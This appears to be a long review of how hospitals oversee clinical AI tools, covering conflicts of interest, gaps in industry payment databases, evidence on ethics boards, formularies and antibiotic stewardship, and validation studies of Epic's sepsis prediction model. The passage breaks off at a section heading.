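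The medical centre's conflict of interest committee had examined the arrangement in detail in 1995. Its members asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. The draft minutes also include a question about how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes omit it. The committee let Wilson keep his shares provided they carried no votes, and it barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. The consent form disclosed in one sentence, without giving amounts, that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome.

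After the death, it emerged that Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify for the trial. The researchers had also not promptly told the FDA about signs of liver damage in earlier patients, and had not told participants that some monkeys had died after much higher doses. Wilson said that money played no role in any clinical decision, and Steinbrook's account does not prove otherwise. Researchers without shares make mistakes like these too. But the committee had recognised the conflict four years earlier, and its remedies left both Wilson and the university with a financial interest. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson was due stock then worth about $13.5 million and the university about $1.4 million, although the share price later fell steeply.

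The university now presumes that such holdings are unacceptable. Its 2003 policy bars clinical investigators from owning any part of a private company that sponsors their trial, or more than $10,000 or 5% of a public one, during the trial and for a year afterwards, though it allows exceptions in "compelling circumstances". An outside panel had advised in 2000 that such holdings might be unwise in clinical trials even if they had no practical effect. The panel contrasted new therapies with ventures such as "computer technology", which it thought involved no responsibility for patients. That distinction no longer holds when a hospital invests in a sepsis alert, which is computer technology used in patient care.

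#### Hospital stakes in technology companies

Large academic hospitals often invest in companies whose products they might use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system venture capital deals, by year* reports that the venture funds of ten academic medical centres took part in at least 453 deals between 2010 and 2024, totalling $12.1 billion, including $1.1 billion in health IT. These totals probably include other investors' money, and they do not show how much went to AI or how often the hospitals later used the products.

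Dunn (2019) reported that venture funds tied to nine hospital systems had invested in one medical device start-up, Gauss Surgical. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told Dunn that it was concerning if a hospital invested seriously in a device and then used it on its own patients. He did not assume dishonesty, but suggested that the hospital might promote the device elsewhere instead.

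In 2018 ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that three insiders at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had founded Paige.AI, a start-up that planned to use AI to diagnose cancer from tissue slides. The hospital gave the company exclusive use of its archive of 25 million slides and received about 9% of the shares. The chair of pathology, the head of a research laboratory and a member of the board's executive committee also held shares, and three more board members had invested. The hospital did not seek rival bids or an independent valuation of the archive.

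Hospital officials said that some board members invested only after outside investors had shown little interest. Memorial Sloan Kettering argued that the project needed a company's funding and infrastructure to validate the technology and bring it to market. Paige.AI was then years from selling a finished product, so the dispute was about how the hospital had licensed its data. A harder question would arise if the hospital later considered using the software, because its reviewers would have to judge the product of a company partly owned by their employer and members of its board. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the hospital also had a stake in Cota, a data analytics start-up.

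#### Payments for adoption and shared revenue

A hospital can have a financial interest in a tool without owning shares. In July 2021, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic, the record vendor, had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, through an "honor roll" programme that also rewarded other technical upgrades. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could meet its requirement for a sepsis model with another vendor's model or their own. This fairly answers the charge that Epic was paying hospitals to choose its own sepsis model, which it said it supplied free. But a hospital could still have lost the payment if its committee judged none of the available models good enough.

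Hospitals may also want a share of what a vendor earns. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, the lawyers Metnick and Rozier-Byrd discuss how hospitals could benefit financially when their data and their clinicians' expertise make a vendor's product more valuable. There is a reasonable case for this, since the hospital contributed to the product. But a hospital that earns a fee for every use of a tool has a reason to keep it running after its performance drops, so the conflict affects monitoring and withdrawal as well as approval.

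#### Models built by the hospital's own staff

A hospital's own data scientists may want their model to succeed even if they own no shares in any company, because their reputations, promotions and research papers depend on it. Committee members may also find it hard to reject a colleague's work. But Nong's survey suggests that the people who build a model are often best able to test it. A committee can use their skill by having them write the test plan and hand over the code, while someone outside the team runs the test and presents the results.

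### What payment databases miss

A committee checking for ties to AI companies will probably start with Open Payments, but it may find nothing there. Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing* reports that David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues searched the database for makers of AI devices on the FDA's list and found $120.2 million in payments between 2017 and 2023, about half of it for research. These payments involved only 79 of the 846 devices. The researchers suspected that gaps in the disclosure rules and patchy compliance explained many of the missing payments.

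In *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025) used the same database but reached a different conclusion. They found $59.3 million in non-research payments to 46,315 clinicians, close to the $61.1 million in Nguyen's study. Nearly all the recipients had accepted food or drink. Annual payments rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million over the period, though this was still only about 1% of what device makers paid clinicians. They could match only 95 of 390 companies to the database but argue that the others probably paid nobody, because a company that has sought FDA authorisation has to report payments.

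Palmer (2025), in *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque*, explains that companies must report payments for a device only if it needs FDA approval or notification before sale and public insurance pays for it directly. Hospitals often buy radiology software as part of a larger service that insurers pay for as a whole, so its maker may not think the rule applies. Bergman and colleagues are therefore probably too confident about radiology, which accounts for most authorised AI devices, even if many small companies really pay no one.

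The two teams disagree less about software that the FDA does not regulate. Shah told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that tools for writing visit notes or drafting replies to patients have had no FDA review and fall outside the study. Most US hospitals now use note-writing software, so the database may have the least information on the tools that a committee reviews most often.

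The database also leaves out many people who choose software. CMS, which runs it, lists the covered recipients as physicians, physician assistants, certain advanced nurses and anaesthesia staff, and teaching hospitals. A payment to a chief information officer, a data scientist or a hospital with no teaching programme would not appear. Genevieve Kanter, one of Nguyen's co-authors, told Palmer that technology assessment committees help decide what hospitals adopt, and that companies do not have to report payments to the non-physician administrators who sit on them.

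### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it, because a committee cannot recuse a member for an interest it doesn't know about. But disclosure is often incomplete. Parker and colleagues heard that applicants left the conflict section blank, that some meetings had no time for declarations, and that members decided for themselves which ties were relevant. José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, resigned in 2018 after reporters found that he had failed to disclose some company ties in dozens of research articles. Even complete disclosure may change nothing. Some of the Australian committees noted a declared conflict and carried on, and the Pennsylvania consent form did not explain what a "financial interest" might mean for patients' safety.

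Recusal works only if the member leaves before the discussion that settles the matter. UCSF Health asks formulary committee members to disclose their interests every year. Members with a conflict must abstain from voting but may join the discussion after declaring the conflict. Under another provision of the charter, members who recuse themselves and the physician championing the request are not present for the deliberation or the vote. The committee should clarify when each rule applies.

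The voting rule also affects how much harm a conflicted member can do. Under UCSF Health's five-vote rule, a small group with ties to a vendor could have considerable influence. Under Michigan Medicine's unanimity rule, one biased yes vote has little effect, but a member with a stake in a competing product could block a better one. The definition of a conflict therefore has to include ties to a vendor's competitors.

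Divestment removes the financial interest itself. The chair of pathology at Memorial Sloan Kettering said he would give up his Paige.AI shares after reporters began asking about them. Selling shares is simple enough for one person, but it does not end a department's dependence on a company's research money. An inventor who divests also still has a professional stake in the product.

Excluding everyone with industry ties would be the most thorough remedy, but it could leave a committee without the expertise it needs. On the Medicaid committees, every endocrinologist and every cancer or blood specialist had received an industry payment. An Australian pharmacist described places where all the doctors in a field benefit from company money through a clinical trial fund, and none of the 29 people interviewed proposed banning members with ties. Nirav Shah, then New York's health commissioner, said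 that heavy disclosure requirements had also discouraged well-qualified candidates from joining unpaid committees in his state.

This is a good reason to hear from such experts but a weak reason to give them a vote. A hospital can ask the specialist for written advice and answers to questions, then seek an independent opinion on the most important points. Medicare's rule is a workable minimum because it requires only some members to be free of ties, but the one physician and one pharmacist it guarantees can easily be outvoted.

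Pooling reviews across hospitals can give them access to experts without conflicts of interest, and it makes any one hospital's conflicts less important. Ethicists have proposed this for US formularies, and the New South Wales advisory group already circulates decisions from major committees to others in the state. But pooling would not have helped much if the nine hospital systems that had invested in Gauss Surgical had reviewed its product together. Hospitals that pool reviews need conflict rules for the group and for any commercial reviewer it hires. Private equity firms own some independent IRBs, for example.

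Hospitals can also limit a company's influence before a request reaches the committee. ProPublica's *With Drug Reps Kept At Bay, Doctors Prescribe More Judiciously* reports on a study by Ian Larkin and colleagues of 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits or gifts from drug sales representatives. They used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at those hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, the average promoted drug's market share fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3%, a relative drop of about 9%.

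The change was statistically significant at only nine of the 19 hospitals, and hospitals that enforced their rules tended to see larger effects. Because the researchers did not assign the restrictions at random, other changes at these hospitals may explain part of the fall. The study measured which drugs doctors prescribed, not whether patients did better. It is still the best evidence here that limiting contact changes what doctors do, since the studies of disclosure and recusal mostly record whether anyone followed the rules.

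### Rules for buying AI

No study has tested these remedies on AI purchases, so the rules below adapt the drug and research evidence to the ways vendors reach hospitals. The rules cost little compared with most clinical software.

- **The application.** The applicant names everyone who wrote part of it, including vendor staff, and lists any payments, shares, research funding, advisory work or role in building the tool. Staff return forms with blanks. A free pilot needs an application too.
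- **The vendor's statement.** The vendor lists everything of value it has given the hospital, its staff and their departments in the past three years. The contract lets the hospital leave if the list proves false.
- **Contact during the review.** Sales staff deal only with the committee's staff until the committee has decided.
- **Members.** The compliance office decides who has a conflict, using a written definition that covers competing products and models built in-house. Conflicted experts answer questions and then leave before the deliberation, and the minutes record when they left.
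- **The hospital's own interests.** The finance office reports any shares, shared revenue or payments for adoption. If there are any, people from outside the hospital run or repeat the local validation and send their results straight to the committee.
- **After approval.** The same rules apply when the committee decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the tool.

The rule on outside validation is the hardest for a small hospital to follow, but small hospitals are the least likely to have a venture fund. They could ask a larger hospital without a stake in the product to validate it.

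Staff should search Open Payments for the company as well as the member. If the company has reported payments to other doctors for the same product, the absence of a physician member's name is some reassurance. If the company has never reported a payment, that absence is no evidence either way, and the committee has to rely on the signed statements.

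## Studies of whether committee review improves outcomes

Conflict-of-interest rules are worth enforcing only if the review they protect helps patients. Researchers have measured how long IRBs take, how consistently they decide and how much money formularies save, but they have rarely tested whether prior review by a committee reduces harm to patients. The best evidence comes from antibiotic stewardship.

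### Research on IRBs

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 empirical studies of US research ethics boards, none of which measured how well the boards protected people in research. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 studies of ethics review worldwide, none of which was a controlled trial. Sixteen of the 198 discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a way that another researcher could measure.

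Of the 198 studies, 147 examined boards' administrative processes and only seven examined research participants. Among the 92 papers that reported surveys, 63 covered board members and four covered participants. Only two studies used data collected over time. One followed up the projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978. It found that investigators had completed 43% of them and abandoned 20%, but these figures do not measure what happened to the participants.

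*Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) sensibly concludes that more studies of staffing, review times and consistency won't show whether review improves outcomes unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. It calls for randomised trials, or for cohort studies that follow groups over time. Researchers could not lawfully assign most clinical trials to have no review, but they could compare two kinds of review, such as a board's usual meeting and one that follows a fixed list of questions.

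IRBs may still be useful despite this gap. Tuskegee and other notorious abuses began before the law required review. But consent rules, press scrutiny and regulators' powers also changed over the following decades, so this history does not show how much the boards contributed. Failures such as the approval of GAO's fictitious device also do not show how often ordinary review prevents harm.

### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

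When an ethics board rejects a dangerous trial, no one can count the patients the trial would have injured. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania give this as one reason why studies of ethics review have concentrated on its burdens and neglected its benefits. These studies also lack a natural comparison group, because most similar research has to go through review.

Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at Advarra, a company that sells ethics review, argued against judging boards by the number of injuries in the studies they approve. Participants can be harmed in a study that a board reviewed well, or escape harm in one that it reviewed badly. He spoke at a federal webinar summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024).

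Whether anyone is injured in a study depends heavily on luck as well as on the quality of review. Suppose each of a study's 100 participants has a 1% chance of serious injury after careful review and a 2% chance after careless review. At least one participant would be seriously injured in 63% of the carefully reviewed studies, while 13% of the carelessly reviewed ones would have no serious injuries. Advarra has an interest in how regulators judge boards, but this arithmetic supports Gelinas's argument.

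Larger studies are less affected by luck, but a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious injuries from 1% to 0.8% of participants. It would need more if it assigned whole boards to one kind of review or the other, because people in the same study share its risks. Without random assignment, a fall in injuries might also be due to sponsors, investigators or hospital staff, who protect participants too.

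Paperwork is much easier to count than outcomes. The federal Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP, 2023) acknowledged that inspections tend to emphasise matters such as whether enough members attended a meeting and whether a consent form contains every required element. It described training, certification and accreditation as proxies for effectiveness. In a 2021 survey of accredited research programmes, 73% of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But only 103 of the 253 administrators surveyed replied, and all of them worked for organisations that had chosen to seek accreditation.

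GAO has suggested measures that assess a board's judgement more directly, including mock protocols and peer audits of meetings. These could show whether a board recognises a danger, but not how much harm it prevents in real studies.

### Federal oversight and the growth of independent boards

A 2023 GAO audit found that federal agencies had never assessed whether IRBs are effective. The FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) together oversee about 2,300 US boards and inspect them for compliance with the rules. OHRP aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. More than 1,600 organisations run boards that review HHS-supported research, so at four inspections a year OHRP would need more than 400 years to visit each organisation once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year.

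OHRP officials told GAO that their recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems. GAO replied that the officials might have found few problems because they had inspected so few boards. The agencies also choose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies each one reviews, and these counts are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards had reported the combined total for each board.

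Independent boards reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The data are incomplete because investigators submit them voluntarily, and they don't cover devices. Pandemic restrictions on universities and hospitals may also have exaggerated the rise in the last two years of that period.

Speed is one reason for the growth of independent boards. Four of them told GAO that a first review took about a week, while three boards attached to institutions reported averages of three to eight weeks. Private equity firms then bought independent boards and merged them. Two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, came to handle about 92% of the drug research that independent boards review.

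Nobody knows whether these changes have made participants safer. Paid members who meet several times a week may review studies better than volunteers who fit the work around other jobs, or the pressure to be quick may make them careless. A hospital that must now rely on an outside board has no accepted measure of that board's quality.

GAO's tracking page lists all four of its recommendations as open, two of them partially addressed, with the latest entries from mid-2024. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Independent boards are only about 2% of all US boards, so they were not underrepresented by number, but the FDA's selections did not reflect how many patients their decisions affect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least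 once every five years.

The other partially addressed recommendation concerns effectiveness. OHRP and the FDA consulted experts and then held the 2024 webinar, which considered four measures: compliance checks after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experience, and the quality of boards' deliberations. None of these has become a federal standard. In *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, Arnold Ventures asks Congress to direct HHS to include patient protection in its standard of effectiveness.

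In 2025 the federal offices responsible for this work shrank. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, noted that SACHRP's March meeting had been cancelled and that its website listed no others. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that the administration had disbanded the committee and cut OHRP to about 10 staff, when full staffing is about 40. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025).

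The number of investigations fell too. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* lists ten active compliance cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and two in the fourth, while quarterly complaints rose from 25 to 40. It lists three active cases for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, none routine. OHRP can handle complaints in other ways, so these figures do not prove that participants are less safe, but an office this small is unlikely to find out soon whether IRBs work.

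### Formularies and patients' health

Studies of formularies report effects on patients, but most examine insurers' formularies rather than hospitals'. An insurer can stop covering a drug that a patient has used for years, whereas a hospital's formulary mainly governs treatment during a stay. These studies are therefore at best a rough guide to the effects of hospital formularies.

The best-known study, *Intended and Unintended Consequences of HMO Cost Containment Strategies* (Horn, Sharkey and colleagues, 1996), found that patients used more medical care in plans with stricter formularies. It followed 12,997 patients in six US health plans (HMOs) for a year, according to the trade magazine Managed Care. The patients had asthma, ear infections, arthritis, ulcers or high blood pressure. One plan had no formulary, and the other five had lists of varying strictness.

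Among similarly ill patients, those in stricter plans saw doctors more often, made more emergency visits and had more hospital stays. Patients in plans with severe restrictions often used twice as many services as those in the plan with none. Horn and colleagues suggested that patients who could not get the most suitable drug may have been treated less well and so needed more care.

The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy replied that the study did not compare the plans before they adopted their formularies. A plan whose members already used a lot of care would have had good reason to tighten its formulary. The academy also objected that visits and admissions are not patient outcomes, and that the study had not shown cause and effect. Both sides had something at stake, because the academy's field is running formularies and the National Pharmaceutical Council, which promotes the study on its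 website, is funded by drug companies.

The academy's point about the baseline is strong, and the small number of plans strengthens it. The study had thousands of patients but only six plans. If formularies had no effect, the plan without one would still have had a one-in-six chance of having the lowest use of care. The same pattern appeared in all five diseases, but this adds less evidence than it seems to because the same six plans supplied every comparison. Horn and colleagues adjusted for other ways in which the plans controlled costs, but six plans are too few to separate the effects of one policy from those of another.

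Later findings are more mixed. *The Impact of Formulary Drug Exclusion Policies on Patients and Healthcare Costs* (2016) reviewed studies of drugs that insurers had removed from their formularies. According to AJMC, which published the review, six exclusions had a positive effect on patients, six had a negative effect and nine were neutral. About four-fifths of the studies suggested savings. In the rest, other spending, such as on additional office visits or hospital stays, offset the insurer's drug savings.

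An even split would make sense if the result depends on the drug and on what replaces it. Soumerai et al. (1993), in *A Critical Analysis of Studies of State Drug Reimbursement Policies*, explain that restrictions can protect patients from needless drugs and their side effects, but can also push them towards substitutes that are less effective or more toxic. Counting policies cannot show which effect is larger, because a minor inconvenience counts as much as a death.

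Another review, of 93 US studies, found that restrictions discourage patients from taking their medicines, according to Managed Care's *Formulary restrictions discourage adherence to medications*. The review grouped preferred drug lists with patient charges and quantity limits, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a committee's choice of drugs.

#### A hospital that controlled costly drugs

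*Clinical and economical impacts of guideline implementation by the pharmaceutical care unit* covers work closer to that of a hospital committee. Pharmacists at a teaching hospital applied guidelines to expensive drugs, including albumin (a blood protein), immunoglobulin (antibodies) and an injected drug that reduces stomach acid. Spending on the drugs fell, but the share of patients who died in hospital rose from 14.9% to 16.4%. The rise remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and other characteristics.

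This result should concern a committee, but it does not show that the controls caused any deaths. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed at the hospital could have contributed. The overall death rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, while the rate rose by 1.4 points among patients given albumin and by less among those given the other two drugs. Because the increase for each drug was smaller than the overall increase, the figures suggest that the mix of patients had also changed. A similar programme for albumin in eight US intensive care units saved an estimated $2.5 million with no significant change in deaths.

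### Randomised trials of antibiotic stewardship

Antibiotic stewardship has much better evidence because hospitals can test it on some patients, doctors or wards and not others. A stewardship team influences how doctors use antibiotics the hospital already stocks, for example by advising doctors, reviewing prescriptions or requiring permission for certain ones.

Davey and colleagues (2017) pooled this research in a Cochrane review, *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients*. They included 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. The main results from the trials compare patients whose doctors were subject to an intervention with patients whose doctors were not.

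| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Result with stewardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment that followed the hospital's antibiotic policy | 29 | 23,394 | 58%, against 43% without |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 14 | 3,318 | 1.95 days shorter |
| Deaths | 28 | 15,827 | 11% in both groups |
| Length of hospital stay | 15 | 3,834 | 1.12 days shorter |

Davey and colleagues had high confidence in the first two results and moderate confidence in the other two. Most of the trials were at high risk of bias, but the main results were similar in those at lower risk. Stewardship clearly changes what doctors prescribe and probably does not increase deaths, though the trials do not show that it reduces them. The evidence that it reduces resistant infections, one of its main purposes, was very uncertain.

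The review also compared two ways of influencing doctors. Restriction limits what they can do, for instance by requiring approval before they use an antibiotic. Enablement helps them choose well, through advice, education or feedback on their own prescribing. Both increased compliance with hospital policy, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Enablement probably worked better when it included feedback, but only a minority of enablement programmes did so.

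Restriction may delay treatment or damage trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. One randomised trial and six other studies raised these concerns, though the evidence was weak. *The Impact of Changes to the Payment Restrictions*, a study of China's national drug list, cites research on insurance rules in which delays over special authorisation were associated with more readmissions and a higher risk of death. A committee that requires permission for urgent treatment therefore needs someone available at any hour to grant that permission.

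Studies without random assignment can make stewardship look far more effective than the randomised trials do. *The Impact of Antifungal Stewardship on Clinical and Performance Measures* reports that 13 of 22 studies found lower death rates with antifungal stewardship programmes. In one study, 29% of patients who saw an infection specialist died within 90 days, against 51% of those who did not. Some of that gap is probably not due to the specialist's care, because a patient who dies on the first day has little chance to see a specialist.

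Small studies can also miss a real effect. *Evaluation of an antibiotic stewardship program for promoting rational antibiotic use* found no significant change in deaths or length of stay in one Chinese intensive care unit. But its estimate of the immediate effect on length of stay ranged from four days shorter to nearly three days longer, so it could not rule out either a large benefit or a serious problem.

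### What this means for AI committees

No study appears to have linked an AI committee's work to patients' outcomes. Neither the published accounts of the committees at UW Health and the Tampa veterans' hospital nor the national surveys compare patients at hospitals with and without a committee, or before and after one began work. A hospital that sets up an AI committee is acting on reasonable analogy, and it should say so when it tells staff or patients what the committee achieves.

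Antibiotic stewardship is the most useful of the analogies, which supports Eaneff and colleagues' decision to model AI oversight on it. For a sepsis alert, the equivalent of feedback would be a regular report showing each ward which alerts its staff acted on, which they dismissed and which patients turned out to have sepsis. Restriction would mean switching the alert off in wards where it had not passed local validation. The trials suggest doing both, although nobody has tested whether nurses and doctors respond to feedback about software as they do to feedback about antibiotics.

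AI committees can also see some of the harm they prevent. An IRB that rejects a trial never learns what would have happened, but a hospital can run a rejected sepsis model as a silent trial, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, and count its missed cases and false alarms. If the model does well, the committee learns that rejecting it may have denied patients a benefit. The count measures the model's errors rather than injuries, because it doesn't show how clinicians would have responded to the alerts.

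A health system with many hospitals could introduce committee oversight at its hospitals in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Before starting, the system should choose which outcomes to measure, such as time to antibiotics for patients with sepsis, deaths, and treatment given to patients who did not need it. Because deaths caused or prevented by one alert will be rare, even a large system may detect only changes in treatment. It would still learn more from those changes than from counting the tools its committee had reviewed.

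## Validation studies and trials of clinical AI tools

Researchers have tested many of the tools that AI committees review, but not the committees themselves. The evidence on the tools ranges from vendors' own accuracy figures to randomised trials. The table ranks it roughly by how much a committee can learn from it before approving a tool.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
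| Vendor's report | Accuracy on data the vendor chose | Accuracy elsewhere, or under another definition of the disease |
| External validation | Accuracy at hospitals that did not build the tool | Accuracy at this hospital |
| Local validation on past records | Accuracy on this hospital's patients | Whether scores arrive in time on live data |
| Silent trial | Accuracy, timing and number of alerts on live data | How staff would respond |
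| Before-and-after study | Whether care or outcomes changed after launch | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Randomised trial | Whether the tool caused the change | Whether the result holds at other hospitals or for later versions |

The order is only a guide, because a small or careless randomised trial can be less informative than a good silent trial. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, propose a similar sequence for AI in radiology and neurosurgery. They point out that developers may train a model on millions of old records and still have no evidence from live use. They also advise setting criteria, before testing starts, for moving to the next stage, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results.

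### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model has been through most of these stages. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score from data in a patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

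In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They set the alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that setting, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

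Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, a prevalence of 6.6%. These three figures give the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12

In 1,000 such hospitalisations, the model would flag 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and 159 of the 934 without it, so about 12% of flagged patients would have sepsis. The study's raw counts give the same percentage, with sepsis in 843 of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations. Staff would examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions gives 15, which does not fit a predictive value of 12%. If staff re-examined patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would examine 109 patients for each case.

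The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one of those 183.

Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results largely because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A committee should therefore ask a vendor how it decided which patients had the disease and when the disease began.

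### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. They compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own patients.

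The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were a fair guide to typical performance, though they understated how much it would vary. The table shows the new version's results when each site set its alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert score needed | PPV | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | Median warning before clinicians acted |
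|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

A high AUROC did not guarantee an early warning. The tool had a much higher AUROC at Emory than at Michigan but left far less time to act. Each hospital also has to set its own alert threshold. At MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

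Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in that period (fifth column). These patients were 30% of the cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to 42% (60% of the remaining 70%).

#### Silent trials at two Massachusetts health systems

Mass General Brigham retrained the new version of the sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own encounters and ran it silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked the same set of patient scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.85 under one used for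 public health surveillance.

The model's performance also depended on the mix of patients. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and many of those patients were probably easy to rule out. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. At the setting that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. Staff would have examined about nine flagged patients for each case caught.

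Tufts Medicine ran the new version silently at three hospitals without retraining it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one when using one score per hospital stay. When the scores were judged hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

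The usual method of taking one score per stay overstates how well a tool performs. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the hours just before sepsis began, but clinicians don't know at the time when those hours are. Vendors and researchers often quote figures calculated this way, so a committee should also ask how many false alerts the tool produces for each true alert over a fixed period.

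Tuttle and colleagues also tested a common remedy for too many alerts: silencing further alerts for eight hours after one goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. At Tufts, however, it lowered the AUROC to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore include the silencing rule in its silent trial.

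#### How to run a silent trial

A silent trial exposes patients to little risk, but hospitals disagree about what permission it needs. The board at Tufts exempted the study from review, while the board at Mass General Brigham approved it and waived consent. In Britain's National Health Service, governance teams approved a silent trial of chest X-ray software as a service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* expects such studies to go through expedited IRB review. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* says there is no formal guidance on how to conduct a silent trial and that researchers use the term inconsistently.

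An AI committee therefore has to write its own protocol, which should specify the software version, the disease definition, the trial length and the results needed to pass. The British team used its results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents, so the work can save time later.

### Why an accurate tool may not help patients

#### The alert comes too late

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined the model's first version in 145,885 emergency visits at two public hospitals in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

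The alert still had a specificity of 95%, and 98% of the patients it did not flag were free of sepsis in the six-hour test. When the researchers simulated an alert that went off at random, it scored about the same on both measures, because most emergency patients don't have sepsis. A committee should therefore not treat either figure on its own as evidence that an alert works well.

Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who studied the first version, suspected that some of its data, such as orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Dutta and colleagues report that the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when her team counted only scores from before treatment. The second version performed better, with an AUROC that was still 0.80 to 0.90 at the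 four health systems before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

#### Staff ignore the alert

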